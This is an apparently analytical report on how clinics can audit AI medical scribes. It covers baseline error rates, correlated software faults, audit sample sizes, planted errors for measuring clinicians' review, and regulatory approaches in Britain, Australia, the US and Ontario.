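### Whether matching the old error rate is enough

Clinics already rely on records that contain errors. One argument is that if signed notes from a scribe contain no more errors than the notes doctors write themselves, patients are no worse off and doctors save time. A scribe would then only have to match the old error rate.

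This follows only if the old error rate is known and both rates were measured the same way. Errors in one kind of note must also be as harmful, and as independent of one another, as errors in the other.

Hardly any clinic knows its error rate from before AI scribes. The best figure for signed notes comes from dictation at two American health systems in 2016, where 7.8% of notes had a clinically significant error, not counting anything the physician dictated wrongly. *Beyond Time Saved* (Ekstrom, 2026) looked at six peer-reviewed evaluations of scribes in real clinics and found no structured comparison of AI notes with human ones. Ekstrom chose the six as illustrations and excluded simulations, so such a comparison may exist elsewhere. But a clinic that wants its own baseline has to measure it while some of its doctors still write their own notes.

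Published studies also count errors differently. Fox and colleagues showed how much an LLM judge's results depend on its instructions. They also cite a study by a vendor's research team (Vachhani and colleagues, 2026) in which the share of flagged content changed almost fourfold when reasonable inferences counted as supported. A scribe could therefore appear to beat the old error rate, or fall short of it, solely because of the auditor's instructions.

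The same number of errors can cause different amounts of harm. In the invented example below, a false normal finding counts as 1 point of harm and a wrong drug or allergy as 20.

| Per 100 signed notes | Written by doctors | Drafted by a scribe |
|---|---|---|
| False normal findings | 20 | 10 |
| Wrong drugs or allergies | 1 | 3 |
| **Total errors** | **21** | **13** |
| **Points of harm** | **40** | **70** |

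With these numbers, the scribe makes fewer errors but does more harm. Different numbers could reverse the result, so a clinic has to compare serious errors separately.

### One fault in thousands of notes

When doctors type their own notes, one doctor's error is usually unrelated to another's. A faulty template or language model can repeat the same error in thousands of notes, which changes what an auditor will see even if the average number of errors stays the same.

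If a clinic produces 10,000 notes a month and each has an independent 1% chance of a certain error, it will average 100 errors a month, with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 10. Nearly every month will have between 80 and 120. Suppose instead that the errors come only from bad software updates, and that each month has a one-in-ten chance of an update that puts the error into 1,000 notes before someone fixes it. The average is still 100, but the standard deviation is 1,000 × √(0.1 × 0.9), or 300, and an auditor would find none of these errors in nine months out of ten, on average.

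A single fault in older software could also affect many patients. The faulty QRISK2 calculator affected up to 270,000 patients, and one error in Oracle Health's code put wrong drug numbers into the records of about 120,000. But a fault in an AI scribe can affect more kinds of information than a fault in a calculator, because the scribe writes about everything in the visit.

How many notes a fault affects depends on how many clinics share the product. *Scaling Up* (C.D. Howe Institute, 2026) describes a Canadian programme that pays for clinicians' scribe licences and supports about 1.2 million patient encounters a month. Most regions let clinicians choose among approved vendors, while Nova Scotia uses a single one. If one product wrote a third of the notes and a fault affected one in 1,000 of them, about 400 notes a month would contain it. Different products often fail on different facts,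 as Anderson and colleagues found with five scribes, so a region that uses several products is less exposed to any one fault.

Shared software also makes two notes about the same patient less independent. If two doctors each independently record the wrong drug in 2% of their notes, both notes will be wrong for 0.04% of patients (0.02 × 0.02). If both use scribe software that transcribes the drug's name incorrectly in the same way, the share could be as high as 2%. A pharmacist who compared the two notes would find no conflict, because both would name the same wrong drug.

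An advantage of repeated errors is that people can reproduce them. A hospital can play the same recording to an AI scribe twice, but it can't test in advance for a tired doctor's slip. Once someone finds a fault in the scribe, the vendor can correct it for every later note, and the hospital can search earlier notes for the same error.

### What rejecting the scribe would achieve

If a clinic turns off its AI scribe for making mistakes, its doctors go back to templates, copied text and memory, all of which produce errors too. Supporters of scribes are right that rejecting AI drafts for errors that human notes also contain leaves patients no safer.

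The reply is a good reason not to demand perfect notes, but it doesn't show that a particular scribe is good enough. That depends on the difference between the error rates of the scribe's notes and typed notes after signing, which few people have measured. A clinic can also keep the scribe and improve the way it checks notes, and most of those checks would find errors in typed notes too.

The number of serious errors that doctors sign depends on how often drafts are seriously wrong and how often doctors correct them, and neither rate is established for visit notes. Suppose a clinic produces 10,000 drafts a month, 5% of them are seriously wrong, and doctors correct a third of those before signing. Doctors would then correct about 167 of the 500 wrong drafts and sign the other 333 uncorrected. The 5% is close to the share of potentially serious errors in the Davis pilot, and the one-third comes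 from the experiment with replies to patients' messages.

| Seriously wrong drafts | Escape if doctors catch a third | Escape if they catch two thirds | Escape if they catch 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (100) | 67 | 33 | 10 |
| 5% (500) | 333 | 167 | 50 |
| 10% (1,000) | 667 | 333 | 100 |

If 3% of the notes these doctors wrote themselves were seriously wrong, the scribe would add 33 such notes a month, but if 4% were, it would prevent 67. The clinic cannot tell which is the case until it has measured the rate of serious errors in its old notes and how often its doctors catch errors.

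### Keeping the recording long enough to audit

An auditor needs a recording of the visit to compare it with the signed note. But some AI scribes do not store recordings or transcripts, according to *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026), a short report from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). GAO warns that this limits how far health care providers can check the tools independently.

Recordings also create a privacy risk. They contain the patient's voice, remarks about relatives, and details the doctor had good reason to leave out of the note, so a leaked recording would expose more than a leaked record. Some patients will refuse to be recorded. If they differ from the others, for example because they came about something embarrassing, an audit of recorded visits won't represent them.

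A clinic can store fewer recordings by deleting most of them soon after the doctor signs the note. It should choose which notes to audit only after they are signed, because doctors may review a note more carefully if they know someone will check it. If a clinic has 10,000 visits a month and its doctors sign promptly, deleting each recording 14 days after the signature would leave about 4,700 in storage at any time, compared with 120,000 after a year of keeping everything. The 14 days must start when the doctor signs, not at the visit, because some doctors sign very late.

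Keeping only the transcript would protect the patient's voice, but an auditor couldn't use it to find mishearings, such as "Iraq" for "Iran". Even the audio may be incomplete. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports that experts are concerned about products that compress the sound before transcribing it and remove parts the software treats as unnecessary. If the clinic stores only the compressed version, its auditor may not be able to hear what the scribe missed.

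### How many notes to check

If a share p of signed notes contains a serious error, the chance that a random sample of n notes contains none is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a sample of 300, that chance falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099.

Finding no errors in 300 sampled notes puts the error rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of notes sampled, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 notes with no errors. In a clinic with 10,000 notes a month, finding no errors in a sample of 300 is still consistent with almost 100 seriously wrong notes a month.

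The calculation assumes that the auditors find every error in the notes they read. If they find only half, the limit doubles to about 2%.

It also assumes that the notes are independent. If the 300 notes are 30 from each of ten doctors, and some doctors review much more carefully than others, the sample contains less information than 300 independent notes would. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of notes per doctor and ρ measures how alike one doctor's notes are. With m = 30 and ρ = 0.1, the 300 notes are equivalent to about 77 independent ones (300 ÷ 3.9), and a clean result only puts the rate below about 4%.

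A random sample also gives little information about unusual visits. If 5% of visits are by telephone, a sample of 300 notes will include about 15 from telephone visits. Finding no invented examinations in those 15 would be consistent with a rate of up to 18% (1 − 0.05^(1/15)). The clinic should sample extra notes from telephone visits and from visits with interpreters. Ekstrom proposes checking each stage in order, starting with transcription errors for each language and accent, then whether the software attributed speech to the right person, then what the note omitted.

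Comparing a scribe's error rate with a baseline takes far more notes than showing that errors are rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 5% and 3.3% of notes, a study would need about 2,250 notes from the scribe and another 2,250 from the baseline. At 15 minutes per note, auditing them would take more than 1,100 hours, which is realistic only if several clinics share the work.

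A software update can make an old audit irrelevant, and clinics may not know when an update has happened. Fox and colleagues could not get a version number from any of the three products they tested. *A Conceptual Model for Ambient AI Adoption* (Biro, Pines and colleagues, 2026) recommends that health systems track versions and repeat a fixed set of test consultations as models change. If an update made the scribe invent an examination in 10% of telephone notes, 30 telephone test cases would have a 96% chance of revealing it (1 − 0.9³⁰). Other test cases could include a doctor who changes the treatment halfway through a sentence and a patient whose answer about allergies is inaudible.

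Biro and colleagues, one of whom works for the scribe vendor Suki, accept that most American health care organisations may be unable to run such tests and would have to rely on results from academic centres and vendors. Relying on those results is reasonable for faults in the software, which every customer shares, but a clinic cannot learn from them how carefully its own doctors review AI-written records.

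### Planting errors to measure reviewers

A clinic can measure its doctors' review by adding known errors to some drafts and counting how many the doctors remove. Let S be the number of planted errors and s the number the doctors catch. They also catch n real errors out of an unknown total N. If real and planted errors are equally easy to catch, the two catch rates are about the same:

n/N = s/S, so N = nS/s.

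Supervisors can use planted errors to estimate how many real errors doctors miss, just as ecologists use marked fish to estimate a fish population (capture–recapture). If doctors catch 10 of 30 planted errors and correct 40 real ones, the drafts contained about 40 × 30/10 = 120 real errors, and the doctors missed about 80 of them.

With only 30 planted errors, the estimate is very rough. Catching 10 of 30 is consistent with a true catch rate of about 19% to 51%, which would put the real total between about 80 and 210. With 300 planted errors and 100 caught, the range for the total narrows to about 100 to 140. If doctors catch none of the planted errors, the formula gives no estimate.

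Planting more errors does not correct the estimate if they are easier or harder to notice than real ones. Invented errors tend to be more conspicuous, because whoever plants them has to think of them. If doctors catch a third of the planted errors but only 15% of the real ones, the 40 corrections imply 267 real errors, not 120. The clinic would believe that doctors had missed 80 errors when they had missed 227. If the planted errors are harder to notice, the estimate will be too high.

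One remedy is to reuse errors that auditors have found in signed notes, because a doctor has already missed them. The clinic should also calculate separate totals for omissions and false statements, because reviewers may be much better at catching one than the other.

The estimate will also be too high if n includes changes of style, so someone has to confirm each correction against the recording. Doctors who know that a test is under way may read more carefully than usual, which would make the result right for the test month but too optimistic for the rest of the year. Planting a few errors every month, without telling doctors which notes contain them, would reduce this problem.

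A planted error must never reach the record, where it could affect treatment. The software would have to withhold the signed note from everyone else until it had restored the correct text and told the doctor about the error. Doctors should agree to the arrangement in advance, and the clinic should not use it for urgent notes. Simulated visits are safer, but a doctor who did not conduct the visit cannot check the draft against memory.

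### Codes, orders and patients' corrections

Auditors can use the same recordings for blinded recoding, counting the bills that are too high separately from those that are too low.

If the scribe can also draft orders, the clinic has to check that each order reached an end state, such as completed or cancelled. The check should start from what the doctor decided in the visit, because an order that the scribe never drafted has no order number to trace.

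Patients can catch some of the remaining errors. The note could come with questions about the facts patients know best, such as their medicines, their allergies and whether anyone examined them. Staff then need the authority to correct the note and any copies of it. Several similar complaints in one month may point to a fault in the software, although the number of corrections doesn't measure the error rate.

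### What authorities ask for

NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* comes closest to these checks. It tells hospitals to ask suppliers for evidence of error and omission rates, to audit their own documentation regularly, and to collect and analyse monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. It also suggests asking how long the supplier keeps audio and transcripts. Users must approve the output before anyone acts on it, but NHS England lists over-reliance by users as a risk.

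These requests fit the evidence that signing leaves many errors in place. But they leave each hospital to define its own accuracy measures, so two suppliers can both report a 5% error rate and mean different things. NHS England keeps a registry of suppliers, but the suppliers certify themselves, and NHS England does only preliminary checks that their submissions are complete. A hospital could ask each supplier to run the same set of recordings and have the same auditors count the errors using the same instructions.

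#### Britain's reliance on clinician review

NHS England's guidance also said that a scribe that summarises would probably count as a medical device, but the British devices regulator, the MHRA, decided otherwise on 29 July 2026. Under its *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), a product is not a device if its maker intends it only to transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes from what people said, for a clinician to review. A product that files its transcripts without review and orders tests by itself is a device. An ordinary summarising scribe is also a device if its maker advertises that it guides diagnosis.

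In all its examples of products outside the rules, the MHRA assumes that a clinician reviews the output. It was interpreting what the law means by a medical purpose, and did not claim that clinicians catch most errors. In the studies of dictated notes and AI summaries, reviewers caught only about half of the significant errors or omissions. The MHRA also writes that "warnings are the lowest level of risk reduction" and expects manufacturers to design risks out first. An instruction to check the draft is much like a warning, because it works only if a busy person follows it.

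The Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* objects that AI scribes decide what is important enough to include, which is a clinical judgement. The college also expects clinicians and hospitals to bear more of the responsibility for errors. In several studies of scribes, most errors were omissions, which supports the first point. The decision drops the Class I registration that suppliers previously needed, and with it some of the manufacturer's duties, such as monitoring products already in use. But Class I is the lowest class of device and did not require certification by an outside body, so no independent test of accuracy is lost.

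On the same day, the heads of the MHRA and of technology at NHS England told hospital leaders in NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026) that users remain responsible for validating the output. They also told boards to consider automation bias and to secure contractual rights to monitor performance and audit compliance, including when the supplier updates its model. Those rights are more useful than the reminder about responsibility, because a hospital can use them to obtain recordings and version numbers.

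#### Australia's line at interpretation

The Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), Australia's regulator of medicines and devices, makes a similar distinction. According to the TGA, a scribe that records, summarises or codes what the clinician said is administrative. It counts as a medical device if it suggests diagnoses or treatments, or generates clinical conclusions of its own.

Information Age's *AI medical scribes could face Australian regulatory hurdle* (2026) reports that the TGA reviewed 12 widely used scribes and found that eight probably had device functions, two were unclear and two were probably not devices. In August a TGA official had announced compliance action and criticised suppliers for lacking monitoring controls, according to The Medical Republic's *TGA flags compliance action on AI scribes as review finds safety concerns* (2026).

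The distinction identifies products that give advice, which can do more harm than products that only take notes. It is less useful for silent errors of meaning, because it depends on what a product is meant to do, not how often it is wrong. A scribe that records a rejected splint as applied has changed the clinical facts, but its purpose is still administrative. Even an administrative scribe has to choose what to include, because any summary leaves something out. The TGA relies on health professionals to verify what administrative scribes enter in the record, so it depends on the same imperfect review as the MHRA.

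#### American questions and Ontario's sign-off

GAO reports that there are few independent studies of accuracy, that errors could lead insurers to pay too much or too little, and that policymakers need more information before they can decide how much oversight is appropriate. It sets no requirements. Its description of the evidence is fair, but if vendors delete the recordings in the meantime, much of the missing information will be impossible to collect.

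Ontario's auditor general made a more specific proposal after testing revealed errors in the notes from all 20 approved scribes. According to Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*, the auditor recommended that vendors build in a control requiring users to attest that they have reviewed each note. The auditor also wanted live demonstrations, more weight on accuracy and a minimum accuracy score. Supply Ontario, the purchasing agency, agreed or partly agreed with all the procurement recommendations.

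A compulsory attestation might stop doctors from filing notes they have never opened, but there is little reason to expect it to do more. American doctors attested to wrong diagnoses in the 1980s, and doctors have signed dictated notes that still contained rows of question marks. An attestation could make matters worse if hospitals treated it as proof that the note was correct.

The minimum accuracy score is more promising, because it would keep the worst drafts from reaching doctors. In Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run*, two Ontario physicians who use scribes argue that the most important recommendation is independent verification of what vendors report. A minimum score needs that verification because vendors ran the Ontario tests themselves.

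Ontario could also test whether the attestation works before requiring it. Half of a group of volunteer doctors would use software with the attestation and half would use software without it, and both halves would receive drafts with planted errors. The trial would need about 130 planted errors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in the catch rate from a third to a half, and somewhat more errors if each doctor received several.
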